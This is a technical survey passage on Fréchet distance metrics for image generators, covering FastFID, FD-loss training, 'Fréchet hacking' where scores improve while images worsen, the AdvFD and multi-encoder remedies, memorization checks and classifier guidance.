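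The CLIP result seems to contradict the equal-FID test, but the two studies used different versions of CLIP, and the StyleGAN2-ADA in this comparison was a weaker baseline, trained on only 10 million images and with an FID of 7.32. It is harder to explain why the human study favoured StyleGAN2-ADA's faces by 32% to 5% while all these distances favoured Projected GAN. A leak of ImageNet categories can't explain why a comparison of image patches misses distorted faces. Sauer and colleagues argue that their model's strength is variety, which is hard to judge from nine images. But its recall on faces was only slightly higher, at 0.464 against 0.445, and participants also rated StyleGAN2-ADA's faces as more varied.

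*Stylized Projected GAN* (2023) suggests a different cause for the distortions: the frozen network may not capture features of a new dataset that its own training data lacked. ImageNet has no category for faces, so a discriminator that receives only EfficientNet's features may be poor at detecting a crooked mouth. Sauer and colleagues give a similar explanation for another fault, in which sharp animal heads appear on blurry or bland backgrounds. Image classifiers lose little accuracy when the background is missing, so the discriminators barely penalize the generator for a poor one. This fits well with the leakage account, because a discriminator that is insensitive to facial detail would explain the distorted faces, and a similar insensitivity in Inception would explain why FID hardly reflects them.

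*StyleGAN-XL* comes closest to a controlled test of the labels. Sauer and colleagues started with a discriminator that used one ImageNet classifier, which gave an FID of 19.51, and added a ResNet-50 as a second network. FID fell to 16.16 when the ResNet-50 was trained on category labels, but only to 18.53 when it was trained without them. Leakage would produce this difference, but these runs generated ImageNet pictures, and a network trained on the categories can also help the generator draw them properly. The researchers do not report human ratings or CLIP distances for the two versions. Repeating the comparison on FFHQ, with human raters, would come much closer to isolating the leak.

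Results from vision-aided training suggest what such a test might find. For the runs with 1,000 FFHQ faces, Kumari and colleagues' selection procedure picked DINO, CLIP and MoBY, none of which was trained on ImageNet labels. FID still fell by 46%, from 19.57 to 10.58. In a blind comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk, people preferred the new images 53.8% of the time for faces, 63.5% for cats and 60.5% for churches, where 50% would mean no preference. These are real improvements, though the one for faces is modest. Preference rates and FID are on different scales, and FID also measures variety, so one can change much more than the other. Still, a large drop in FID can come with a small visible gain even when the discriminator uses no network trained on ImageNet labels.

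### Generators that learn from DINOv2

The same problem could affect newer diffusion models that learn from DINOv2, which researchers also use to score generators. REPA trains a diffusion model so that its internal features match those DINOv2 computes from the clean image. With a representation autoencoder (RAE), the diffusion model generates the features of a pretrained encoder such as DINOv2, and a separate decoder turns them into pixels.

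Both GAN teams kept Inception out of their discriminators because FID depends on it. A model trained and scored with DINOv2 lacks that separation, so the risk of leakage is greater. The benefit may also be greater, because DINOv2 usually responds to the whole image, which leaves a generator less room to get the face wrong while matching its features than while matching a classifier's. It is unclear how much of these models' advantage in DINOv2 distance comes from leakage. A test like the one on FFHQ could help answer this by having people blindly compare pictures from two models with the same DINOv2 distance, one trained with DINOv2 and one without.

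Averaging over several encoders makes the score depend less on any one of them. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) introduced FDr6 partly because a single encoder can hide large differences in quality. FDr6 is the ratio of a generator's distance to that of real validation images, averaged over six encoders. Suppose the ratio is 6 in every encoder. If leakage halves it in one and leaves the others unchanged, the average only falls to 5.5. It falls further if other encoders in the set respond to the same features as the one used in training.

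## Using the Fréchet distance as a training loss

Resampling and pretrained discriminators lower FID indirectly, but a generator can also train on FID itself. Every stage of the calculation is differentiable, from pixels to Inception features to the final distance, so a program can work out how each generated pixel affects the score and adjust the generator's parameters to lower it. For years this was impractical because the calculation was slow and needed tens of thousands of images, far more than fit in one training step. Researchers solved the speed problem in 2020 and the sample-size problem in 2026.

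### FastFID

The slow part of calculating the Fréchet distance was (CC′)^½, the square root of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020), in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, found that it took about 10 seconds on their workstation, and training would have to repeat it at every step. Their algorithm, FastFID, gets the same answer from a much smaller matrix.

FID needs only the trace of the square root, and the trace of any matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of the square root are the square roots of the eigenvalues λ_i of CC′, so

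Tr (CC′)^½ = Σ √λ_i(CC′)

Now take a batch of n generated images. Subtract the batch mean from each image's features, divide by √(n − 1), and make the results the columns of a matrix Z with 2,048 rows and n columns. The covariance of the batch is then C′ = ZZᵀ, which makes CC′ the product of CZ and Zᵀ. Reversing the order of two factors leaves the nonzero eigenvalues of their product unchanged, so

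Tr (CC′)^½ = Σ √λ_i(ZᵀCZ)

The new matrix is only n × n. With 128 images, it has 256 times fewer entries than the original, and the result is exact. Computing FID for such a batch took 0.23 seconds instead of 12.15, which saves about 13 days over 100,000 training steps.

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj added FID to the ordinary loss of three GANs. At each step, they compared 128 generated images with the entire training set. They scaled FID to the size of the discriminator's loss, because FID's gradients could otherwise be 50 times larger and would break the training. The table shows averages over three runs.

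| Model | Dataset | FID, ordinary training | FID, with FID in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGAN | CIFAR-10 (small pictures of objects) | 21.81 | 11.48 |
| DCGAN | CelebA (faces) | 15.67 | 11.03 |
| SAGAN | ImageNet | 129.48 | 97.64 |

SNGAN's new score on CIFAR-10 was better than the published scores of two newer designs, SAGAN (13.4) and BigGAN (14.73). The researchers trained against one set of photographs and measured FID against another. This guards against memorization, but a generator could still exploit Inception, because both the training loss and the evaluation use that network. They recommended labeling any model trained on FID so that comparisons stay fair.

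To see whether the pictures improved, they took a pretrained BigGAN, discarded its discriminator, trained the generator on FID alone and tracked 64 of its images. All 64 changed visibly, so the generator was not just making imperceptible changes to fool Inception. Each time they repeated the experiment, a dog without a head gained ears, eyes or a head. A bird without a beak gained something like a beak.

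Some of the dogs ended up with two heads. The researchers suggest that if one Inception feature responds to heads, FID's first term compares the average amount of "head" in the real and generated sets. A generator that draws too few heads can then lower its FID by adding more, and the average is the same whether two heads go on two dogs or one. The second term compares how often features such as heads and eyes occur together, which may favour more complete animals. The dog and the bird are hand-picked examples, so they show that training on FID can improve a picture, but not how often it does.

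### Why one batch is not enough

A covariance estimated from a small batch is wrong in a systematic way. Suppose an encoder has only two features, uncorrelated and each with variance 1, and a perfect generator reproduces them exactly. Any two images lie on a single line in this space, so a batch of two has some variance v along the line and none across it. The second term of the Fréchet distance is then

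2 + v − 2√v = 1 + (1 − √v)²

The 1 is a penalty for the missing direction, and every pair of images incurs it. The rest of the expression is smallest when v = 1. But a perfect generator's pairs have v = 2 on average, because the variance of both features falls along one line. Training on pairs would therefore push even a perfect generator to make its images more alike.

Inception's features have 2,048 dimensions, but those of a batch of 1,024 images can vary along at most 1,023. Researchers usually address this by measuring FID on 50,000 images, but storing the data needed to compute gradients for that many would take far too much memory.

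### FD-loss

Yang and colleagues, who introduced FDr6, solved this in the same paper by separating the images that supply the statistics from those that supply the gradient. In their method, FD-loss, most of the statistics come from images made in earlier steps, which the program treats as constants. It works as follows:

1. Compute the mean m and covariance C of the real images' features once, over the whole training set.
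2. Generate 50,000 images with the base model. Store the mean of their features f, and the average S of the products ffᵀ.
3. Generate a new batch of 1,024 images and compute its own mean and average product.
4. Blend the stored and new statistics:
   m′ = β m_stored + (1 − β) m_batch
   S′ = β S_stored + (1 − β) S_batch
   C′ = S′ − m′m′ᵀ
5. Compute the Fréchet distance between (m, C) and (m′, C′). Send its gradient back through the new batch only, and update the generator.
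6. Store m′ and S′, and return to step 3.

The setting β is normally 0.999, so the new batch makes up only 0.1% of the statistics. This shrinks the gradient without changing its direction, and the optimizer rescales it anyway. A variant keeps a queue of features from the most recent images, adding the new batch and dropping the oldest features at each step.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation*, describe where the gradient moves each image. It follows the cheapest way of turning the generated Gaussian into the real one. With a single feature, an image at z moves towards

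T(z) = m + (σ/σ′)(z − m′)

where σ and σ′ are the real and generated standard deviations. In the first toy example of FID, the real mean and standard deviation were 0 and 1, and the generated ones were 0.5 and 0.8. An image at 0.5 therefore moves towards 0, and one at 1.3 towards 1. An image at 2.5 gets no push at all, because T(2.5) = 2.5. The loss never compares a generated picture with a particular photograph, so a distorted picture whose features are already in the right place gets no correction.

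### How large the population should be

Yang and colleagues tested the method on pMF-B, a small model that turns noise into an image in a single pass. They trained it further on ImageNet images at 256 × 256 pixels, using Inception as the only encoder.

| Source of the statistics | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before the extra training | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Current batch only | 3.84 | 17.06 |
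| Queue of 5,000 | 1.05 | 11.89 |
| Queue of 50,000 | 0.89 | 10.91 |
| Queue of 500,000 | 1.22 | 17.67 |
| Running average, β = 0.999 | 0.81 | 10.81 |

Training on the current batch alone made the model worse, even on the score the training was meant to improve. A queue of 5,000 was enough to reverse that. With a queue of 500,000, FID was still much better than the base model's, but FDr6 was worse.

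Age can't fully explain the longest queue's poor result, which the paper attributes to stale features from earlier versions of the generator. At 1,024 images per step, that queue drops features older than about 490 steps. The statistics in the running average are about 1,000 steps old on average, yet the running average gave the best FID in the table.

### Are 128 images enough?

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj concluded that 128 generated images are sufficient for training, because lowering FID on such batches also lowered it on 10,000 images in all three experiments. Yet Yang and colleagues found that training with even 1,024 images made their model worse. Both results can be right, because the experiments differed in two ways.

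First, the GANs started much further from the real data. If a generator's FID is 20 or 130, training on a badly biased estimate can still improve it. At an FID of 3.31, the bias may be larger than the remaining error.

The GANs also kept their discriminators. When Mathiasen and Hvilshøj removed SNGAN's discriminator after 1,000 steps, the generator started producing unrealistic artifacts. They had seen similar artifacts when they trained Glow, a model without a discriminator, on both FID and Glow's usual loss. They suspect that a discriminator learns to detect and penalize such artifacts. *AdvFD* (2026) added an adversarially trained network to FD-loss to counter similar problems.

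Neither study separates the two explanations, but the claim that 128 images suffice doesn't hold in general. Fewer images than that can carry gradients if others supply the statistics, and later work described below used only 16.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, object to using stored features because features from an older generator bias the gradient. They instead generate a large new batch at every step and process it in pieces to save memory. With computing time fixed, they got the best results from batches of more than 2,048 images. Their loss is closer to KID than to the Fréchet distance, so that batch size may not apply to FD-loss, but the result suggests that small batches are a problem for other distances too.

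### Record scores in a single step

Yang and colleagues then trained larger models for longer, either with Inception alone or with Inception, MAE and SigLIP2 together. MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and SigLIP2 learned from captioned images. Besides pMF, they used iMF, another one-step family, and JiT, a diffusion model that normally takes 50 steps. The table shows four of their nine models at this resolution. After training, all of them generate an image in one pass.

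| Model | FID before | FID, Inception only | FID, three encoders | FDr6 before | FDr6, Inception only | FDr6, three encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-B | 3.31 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 13.70 | 10.66 | 3.50 |
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 6.87 | 4.86 | 1.89 |
| iMF-XL | 1.82 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 8.39 | 6.01 | 2.45 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 7.66 | 10.18 | 2.65 |

The lowest FID, 0.72, beat every earlier system in the paper's comparison, including ones that pass through the network hundreds of times per image. But real ImageNet validation photographs have an FID of 1.68, so the lower score can't mean that the generated images are more realistic than photographs. FID also now barely distinguishes the models. With Inception alone, pMF-B and pMF-H differ by only 0.05 in FID, although pMF-H has eight times as many parameters and less than half the FDr6.

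Part of the gain comes from greater variety. Training pMF-H with three encoders raised its recall, which measures variety, from 0.59 to 0.68. Its precision, the share of generated images whose features lie close to those of real ones, fell from 0.80 to 0.77. Both scores moved closer to those of the validation photographs, which are 0.66 for recall and 0.75 for precision.

Turning JiT into a one-step model is arguably the more useful result. Researchers normally do this by distillation, which trains a fast model to reproduce the behaviour of a slow one. FD-loss doesn't require a slow model. Training makes JiT generate each image in a single step and reduces the Fréchet distance between the generated images and the real ones. Each random input can lead to any picture, as long as the generated set as a whole has the right statistics.

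The unmodified JiT-L, the middle-sized model, had an FID of 2.59 with 50 steps and 291.59 with one. After training with three encoders, it reached an FID of 0.85 in one step, and its FDr6 was 3.29, down from 10.73 for the unmodified model with 50 steps. Training with Inception alone lowered FID further, to 0.77, but raised FDr6 to 12.86.

The researchers also converted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which normally makes 56 passes through its network, into a one-step model. A version trained on 3 million web photographs tended towards photorealism, while one trained on 60,000 stylized pictures made by GPT-4o picked up their illustrated look. The paper illustrates these differences with sample images rather than measuring them with scores.

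### What people preferred

Yang and colleagues ran a human study because they worried that FDr6 might be just a broader score that a generator could still exploit. Voters saw two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet category, without knowing where either came from, and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. The program randomized which grid was on the left. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes. The preference score is

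preference = W + T/2

where W is the share of votes a model won and T the share of ties.

Voters compared each post-trained model with its own base model, using the same starting noise for both, and preferred the post-trained version in all three families. They also compared three generators with real validation photographs. The post-trained pMF-H did best of the three, but voters still preferred the photographs. FID ranks the model above the photographs (0.77 versus 1.68, where lower is better), while FDr6 ranks the photographs higher, as the voters did.

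All the post-trained models in this study used the three encoders. The votes are therefore good evidence that FD-loss can improve pictures, but they don't show that people would prefer the models with an FID of 0.72, which were trained on Inception alone. Yang and colleagues judged by eye that Inception-only training improved pMF-B, although it did not give the best samples. The votes also come from a small group of people, who averaged about 170 votes each.

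### Other kinds of generator

An autoregressive image generator builds a picture by predicting a sequence of tokens, which are small visual pieces from a fixed vocabulary. This creates two problems for FD-loss. Choosing a token is a discrete step, so gradients can't pass through it. These models also normally learn to continue sequences taken from real pictures, but when generating they have to continue their own.

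Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy*, solve both problems by running the generator twice. The first run produces a sequence of tokens without tracking gradients. The second run takes that sequence as input and computes the probability of every possible token at each position. The method then builds an image from the most probable tokens and uses it to compute the Fréchet distance. It computes the gradient as if the image were built from a blend of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. This gradient is approximate and ignores how earlier tokens affect later ones.

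Even so, FID fell by 41.4% on average across eight models, and FDr6 by 52.0%. The best FID fell from 2.42 to 1.43. These runs used batches of only 16 images, with a running average supplying the rest of the statistics. The model had to be fed its own sequences. When Zhang and colleagues used sequences from real pictures instead, the FID of one model, VAR-d16, rose from 3.32 to 43.07. Three of the six encoders in FDr6 were also used in training, so Zhang and colleagues do not treat the drop in FDr6 as fully independent evidence.

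Medical image generators can be tested without relying on an image quality score. In *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models that draw a scan from a map of the organs and tumours it should contain. They used a queue of 5,000 images and sent gradients through 16 at a time. They used the synthetic scans to help train a second network to outline tumours, and tested that network on real patients. The Dice score measures how well the predicted and true outlines overlap, with 100 as a perfect match.

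On two sets of liver scans, FD-loss raised the tumour Dice score from 46.9 to 52.3 and from 60.9 to 64.5, compared with synthetic scans from the same generator without the loss. Both of its terms were needed, since on the first set matching only the means gave 27.3 and matching only the covariances gave 41.7, both worse than not using FD-loss. On brain scans, FD-loss gained only one or two points, and ordinary augmentation, such as rotating and stretching the real scans, gave slightly higher Dice scores.

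The liver results are the best evidence so far that FD-loss can make images more useful, not just improve a related score. They may be somewhat optimistic, because Marshall and colleagues report the best of four encoders for each dataset and seem to have chosen it using the same test patients. With Inception as the encoder, the liver tumour scores were lower than without FD-loss.

*Fréchet Distance Loss on Speech Representations for Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to speech, and *ViRDM* (2026) applies a related form of distribution matching to video. Zhang, Shi and colleagues replace the single Gaussian with a Gaussian mixture, which further lowered the FDr6 of pMF-H from 1.89 to 1.45.

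## How Fréchet training goes wrong and what has been tried

A generator trained on a Fréchet distance can keep lowering it after its pictures have stopped improving, or while they get worse. *AdvFD* introduced the term Fréchet hacking for this. It happens because the encoder used to measure the distance stays frozen during training, so training does little to correct faults that the encoder barely responds to.

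### Choosing the encoder

Yang and colleagues trained the small one-step generator pMF-B on one encoder at a time and scored each result with the six that make up FDr6. The score averages one ratio for each encoder i:

FDr_i(G) = FD_i(G, T) / FD_i(V, T)

FDr6(G) = ( FDr_1(G) + … + FDr_6(G) ) / 6

G is the set of generated images, T is ImageNet's training set, and V is its 50,000 validation photographs. The six encoders are Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2 (a newer network trained on ImageNet's categories), DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. The validation photographs score 1 by definition. Their FID is 1.68, so a generator with an FID of 0.81 has an Inception ratio of 0.81 / 1.68 = 0.48.

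The last column of the table, calculated from the published ratios, shows how much the average ratio fell for the encoders not used in training.

| Encoders used in training | FID | FDr6 | CLIP ratio | Fall in the unused encoders' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 | – |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 | 20% |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 8.46 | 19.66 | 37% |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 | 32% |
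| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 | 43% |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 | 38% |
| SigLIP2 and Inception | 0.89 | 5.95 | 13.75 | 42% |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 | 57% |

Training on Inception gave the best FID but not the best samples. Training on SigLIP2 more than doubled FID and cut FDr6 by more than half. Yang and colleagues report that models trained on newer encoders produced objects with better structure, but their evidence is sample images, not ratings.

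FDr6 overstates how well SigLIP2 works as a training target. It is a plain average, so the encoders with the largest ratios dominate it. SigLIP2 and CLIP supply two thirds of the base model's FDr6, while Inception supplies about 2%. Training on SigLIP2 cut the SigLIP2 ratio from 31.03 to 3.61, which accounts for 58% of the fall in FDr6. When each run is scored only on the encoders it wasn't trained on, MAE and ConvNeXt do about as well as SigLIP2, and Inception is still clearly the weakest choice.

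Even so, training on Inception improved pMF-B's ratio in all six encoders. The damage is clearer in JiT, whose FDr6 got worse. The largest JiT had an MAE ratio of 13.21 after training on Inception alone, compared with 5.65 for the unmodified model with 50 steps.

### Beating real photographs

Some generators achieve a better FID than the validation photographs' 1.68 without using FID as a loss. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, MAR-H scores 1.56, REPA-E 1.17 and BAR-L 1.01.

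FID compares each set with the training photographs. The validation photographs are a separate sample, but a generator learns from the training set. FD-loss directly trains it to match that set's mean and covariance. Sampling error probably doesn't explain all of the validation photographs' 1.68, because some generators, also scored on 50,000 images, reach 0.72. The training and validation photographs presumably differ a little.

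The votes in the FD-loss study showed that generated pictures can get a lower FID than real photographs without being more realistic. Distances measured with other encoders can mislead in the same way. After training on three encoders, pMF-H, the largest model in its family, scores better than real photographs (a ratio below 1) in Inception (0.46), MAE (0.35) and ConvNeXt (0.57), although it never trained on ConvNeXt. It scores worse than them in DINOv2 (1.74), SigLIP2 (2.46) and CLIP (5.77). Its FDr6, the average of these six ratios, is 1.89. If a later model gets an FDr6 below 1, that won't prove its pictures are realistic. Feng and colleagues conclude that training can push any single encoder's distance below that of real photographs while the samples remain visibly fake.

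### Could the generators be copying?

A generator could also score better than the validation photographs by memorizing the training photographs. An exact copy of the training set would have an FID of 0 and an FDr6 of 0, because all six distances use the training set as their reference. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) treats FID as a secondary measure for this reason.

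In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026), models trained on small datasets reproduced their training images. FID fell as these datasets grew, because more memorized images cover more of the data. Just past the size at which copying stopped, the models produced new but blurred images, and FID rose before falling again as the datasets grew further. FID does not penalize copying, and here it gave better scores to copies than to blurred new images.

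Both studies detect copies by comparing each generated image with its two nearest training images:

r = d₁ / d₂, where an image counts as memorized if r < 1/3

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest training image and d₂ the distance to the second nearest. A new picture is usually about equally far from both, so r is close to 1. A copy is much closer to its original than to any other training image. The test can miss a copy if the training set contains near-duplicates of the original, since both distances are then small.

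*Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) tested some of the large ImageNet generators for memorization by giving each model part of a training image's token sequence and letting it complete the rest. VAR-d30 reproduced 698 training images almost exactly, and MAR-H reproduced fewer. Yet VAR-d30's FID is 1.97, worse than the validation photographs' 1.68, while MAR-H's is 1.56. If copying brought FID below 1.68, we would expect VAR-d30 to have the lower score. The 698 images are also a tiny part of a training set of about 1.28 million. Still, two models with different designs are weak evidence, and such an attack finds only some of what a model has memorized.

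Copying is an even less likely explanation for the gains from FD-loss. Its extra training uses only the feature statistics of real images, not the images themselves, so the generator can't learn to reproduce new photographs at that stage. However, the base model was already trained on the photographs, and the extra training could make it reproduce the ones it had memorized more often. Running the nearest-neighbour test before and after the extra training would show whether this happens.

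An easier check is to report the generator's distance to both the training set and the validation set, as *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) does. A generator that copies training images should be much closer to the training set. But a generator that only fits the training set's statistics very closely would show the same gap, so a gap would be a reason to look for copies, not proof of them.

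### Noise that improves the score

In its clearest demonstration of Fréchet hacking, *AdvFD* froze the generator pMF-B and searched for one fixed noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every generated image. The resulting pattern covered the images in visible fine-grained artifacts, yet FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. Switching to the unmodified pMF-L, which has more than three times as many parameters, lowers FID only to 2.72.

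This is worse than the perceptual null space that resampling exploits, because here the pictures visibly deteriorate as the score improves.

To look for the same effect in ordinary training, the researchers then trained JiT-B, the smallest JiT, on Inception alone. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4%, while its ratio in CLIP, which the training didn't use, rose by 8.5%. An 8.5% rise in one encoder is modest and could partly reflect a quirk of CLIP. But a developer following only FID would have seen a large improvement and continued training.

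Yang and colleagues deliberately made the failure much more extreme by training pMF-B on Inception-based scores, including the Inception Score, at 100 times the usual learning rate. The Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for real validation photographs, and FID improved from the base model's 3.31 to 2.09. But the pictures had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours, and FDr6 rose from 13.70 to 50.66. Their early experiments had repeatedly produced models with poor pictures and FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1, which led them to develop FDr6.

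### Training on several encoders

The most direct remedy is to train on several frozen encoders, so that one may detect what another misses. Their distances can't simply be added up. For the base pMF-B, the distance is 18.77 in SigLIP2 and 0.59 in MAE, so MAE would hardly count. Yang and colleagues divide each distance by its own current value:

loss = Σ_i FD_i / ( [FD_i] + 0.01 )

The brackets mark a value that the program treats as a constant when it computes the gradient. Every term is then close to 1, and a 1% drop in any encoder's distance lowers the loss by about the same amount.

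Training on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together lowered FDr6 from 13.70 to 4.20, but those three models make up half of FDr6. The CLIP ratio is a better guide because the training didn't use CLIP. It fell from 23.30 to 10.84 with SigLIP2 alone, rose to 13.75 when Inception was added, and fell to 9.81 when MAE was added too. Inception mainly helped by restoring FID.

CLIP may not be fully independent of SigLIP2, because both learned from captioned images. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) does not count a metric as held out if its encoder is the same as, or closely related to, one used in training, so it disqualifies DINOv2 for a model trained with DINO, its predecessor. CLIP and SigLIP2 are a borderline case under this rule. But the ratio in DINOv2, which learned without captions, also fell, from 10.13 to 4.65, so the gain isn't limited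 to encoders of one type.

Using several encoders doesn't guarantee a visible gain. In *Sphere Encoder 2*, Yue, McLeish and colleagues (2026) added a lightly weighted Fréchet term to their generator's training, using three encoders, including Inception. The term cut the Inception ratio by 34% to 46% across two model sizes and three numbers of sampling steps. For the smaller model with four steps, FID fell from 4.89 to 3.07, but they found samples with and without the term "visually indistinguishable".

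When the larger model generated in one step, FID fell from 8.59 to 5.14 but FDr6 rose from 11.96 to 13.97, with worse ratios in ConvNeXt, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. Yue and colleagues suggest that this model already matched the newer encoders well and lost some of that match in exchange for a closer match to Inception. With two or four steps, FDr6 improved. They recommend dropping the term when the model will be evaluated by people or on prompt-following tests.

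Feng and colleagues use a larger and more varied panel of encoders and adjust each one's weight during training to keep them in balance. They evaluate the result with a sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of features along many single directions, so the score and the loss use different formulas. This protects against a generator that exploits the loss formula, but not against faults that every encoder on the panel misses.

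### Training an encoder against the generator

AdvFD keeps the three frozen encoders and adds one that changes during training. This encoder starts as a copy of Inception, and training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold all the encoders fixed. Update the generator to reduce the Fréchet distances in the three frozen encoders, plus a small multiple of the distance in the fourth.
2. Hold the generator fixed. Update the fourth encoder to increase the distance between real and generated images in its own features.

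The second step runs once for every two generator updates. It makes the fourth encoder more sensitive to the remaining differences between generated and real images, which the generator then has to correct. This resembles a GAN, except that the encoder only supplies features for comparing means and covariances, instead of scoring each image as a discriminator does.

The fourth encoder could cheat by making its numbers larger. Multiplying every feature by c multiplies the Fréchet distance by c², without revealing any new difference between the images. To prevent this, the method whitens the features, which means it rescales them by the statistics of the real images:

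f̄ = (C + εI)^(−½) (f − m)

Here m and C are the mean and covariance of the real images' features in the current encoder, I is the identity matrix, and ε is 0.001, which avoids dividing by nearly zero. Suppose one feature has a mean of 2 on real images and 4 on generated ones, with a standard deviation of 4 on both. The distance is (4 − 2)² = 4. If the encoder doubles the feature, the distance rises to (8 − 4)² = 16. After whitening, the generated mean is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5 before the doubling and (8 − 4)/8 = 0.5 after it, so the distance is 0.25 both times.

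Without whitening, the size of the fourth encoder's features grew by several orders of magnitude and the images degraded severely. The next table compares this run with other remedies on JiT-B. The trained-encoder column averages the ratios for SigLIP2, Inception and MAE, calculated here from the published averages. The held-out column averages those for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP.

| Training | FID | Trained encoders | Held-out encoders |
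|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss with three encoders | 1.00 | 2.61 | 8.45 |
| FD-loss, trained for longer | 1.71 | 6.77 | 8.63 |
| With a fourth encoder, frozen | 1.62 | 13.33 | 8.71 |
| With a discriminator for image patches | 0.90 | 2.24 | 8.90 |
| With guidance from a diffusion model | 1.77 | 5.05 | 6.75 |
| AdvFD without whitening | 10.69 | 76.46 | 40.54 |
| AdvFD | 0.79 | 1.81 | 6.03 |

AdvFD improved the average score by 31% on the encoders used in training and by 29% on held-out encoders, so the gain carried over almost fully. The patch discriminator improved scores on the training encoders but worsened them on the held-out ones, as expected from Fréchet hacking. Guidance from a diffusion model had the opposite effect, worsening FID but cutting the held-out average by 20%. That is a better result than the paper's description of "limited gains" suggests.

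The researchers ran FD-loss for longer to check that AdvFD's advantage didn't come from extra computing time, and they froze the fourth encoder to check that it has to adapt. Both controls support AdvFD. But in both runs the trained encoders' ratios became much worse while the held-out ones barely moved, which looks more like unstable training than Fréchet hacking. The controls are therefore weaker evidence about hacking than the noise pattern or the divergence between Inception and CLIP.

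### Are AdvFD's own tests held out?

The held-out average excludes every encoder that supplied a gradient, so it is a fairer test than FDr6. But one of its three encoders, ConvNeXt, learned to classify ImageNet's categories, as Inception did, so it is only partly independent of the training.

The researchers also compared several versions of the method on this same average and adopted the best. On JiT-B, the held-out average ranged from 6.03 to 7.34 across four weights for the fourth encoder's term, and from 6.03 to 7.63 across four choices of encoder. Picking the best version may have made the result look a little better than it should, but it can't have produced the whole gain, because even the worst version beats FD-loss's 8.45. The larger JiT models are a better test, since they reuse the weight that did best on JiT-B. The next table gives their results and those of Zhang and colleagues,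 who replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture.

| Model | FID: FD-loss | FID: AdvFD | FID: mixture | Held-out: FD-loss | Held-out: AdvFD | Held-out: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.28 | 8.45 | 6.03 | 5.70 |
| JiT-L | 0.77 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 5.46 | 3.20 | 2.96 |
| JiT-H | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 4.44 | 2.93 | 2.57 |
| pMF-H | 0.77 | 0.74 | 1.07 | 2.69 | 2.50 | 1.88 |

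AdvFD cut the held-out average by 41% on JiT-L and 34% on JiT-H, so its gain on JiT-B didn't come only from tuning. The gain on pMF-H was only 7%, perhaps because that model could already generate good images in one step, which left less to correct.

The mixture has the best held-out average and the worst FID on all four models. The version in the table doesn't use a Fréchet distance as its loss, so its low ratios are less likely to come from exploiting the formula. But it still trains on the same three frozen encoders, and the held-out average compares means and covariances with those of the training set. *AdvFD* supports its claims about appearance with sample images. A blind vote between FD-loss, AdvFD and the mixture, like the one that compared FD-loss with its base models, would show whether people can see the differences these ratios measure.

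## Steering sampling with classifier and CLIP gradients

Guidance steers each image with the gradient of a score computed on that image alone. It leaves the generator unchanged, unlike training on a Fréchet distance. Researchers first computed the score with image classifiers, then with CLIP, and more recently with models of human preference.

### The classifier guidance update

At each sampling step, a diffusion model predicts a mean μ and a covariance Σ for the next, slightly less noisy image, and draws that image from a Gaussian distribution. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, shift the mean before the draw:

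next image ~ N( μ + sΣg, Σ ), where g = ∇ log p(y | x_t)

Here x_t is the current noisy image, y is the category the user wants, and p(y | x_t) is the probability that a separate classifier gives to that category. The gradient g is the direction of pixel changes that raises the log of this probability fastest. The guidance scale s sets how strongly this gradient steers sampling.

Multiplying the gradient of log p by s gives the gradient of log pˢ, so a guided model approximately draws images in proportion to

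p(x) · p(y | x)ˢ

Suppose the classifier gives the right category a probability of 90% for one image and 50% for another. With a guidance scale of s = 1, guidance multiplies the first image's likelihood relative to the second by 1.8. With s = 10, the factor is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. A large scale therefore concentrates sampling on the images for which the classifier gives the right category the highest probability.

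The table shows the effect on ImageNet pictures at 256 × 256 pixels, for a generator that doesn't receive the category and for one that does.

| Generator | Scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without category | No guidance | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without category | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without category | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
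| With category | No guidance | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With category | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With category | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

When the generator wasn't given the category, scaling the classifier gradient by 1 was too weak. The classifier assigned the intended category a probability of about 50%, but the images didn't look like that category. A higher scale raised the probability to close to 100% and made the images match the category.

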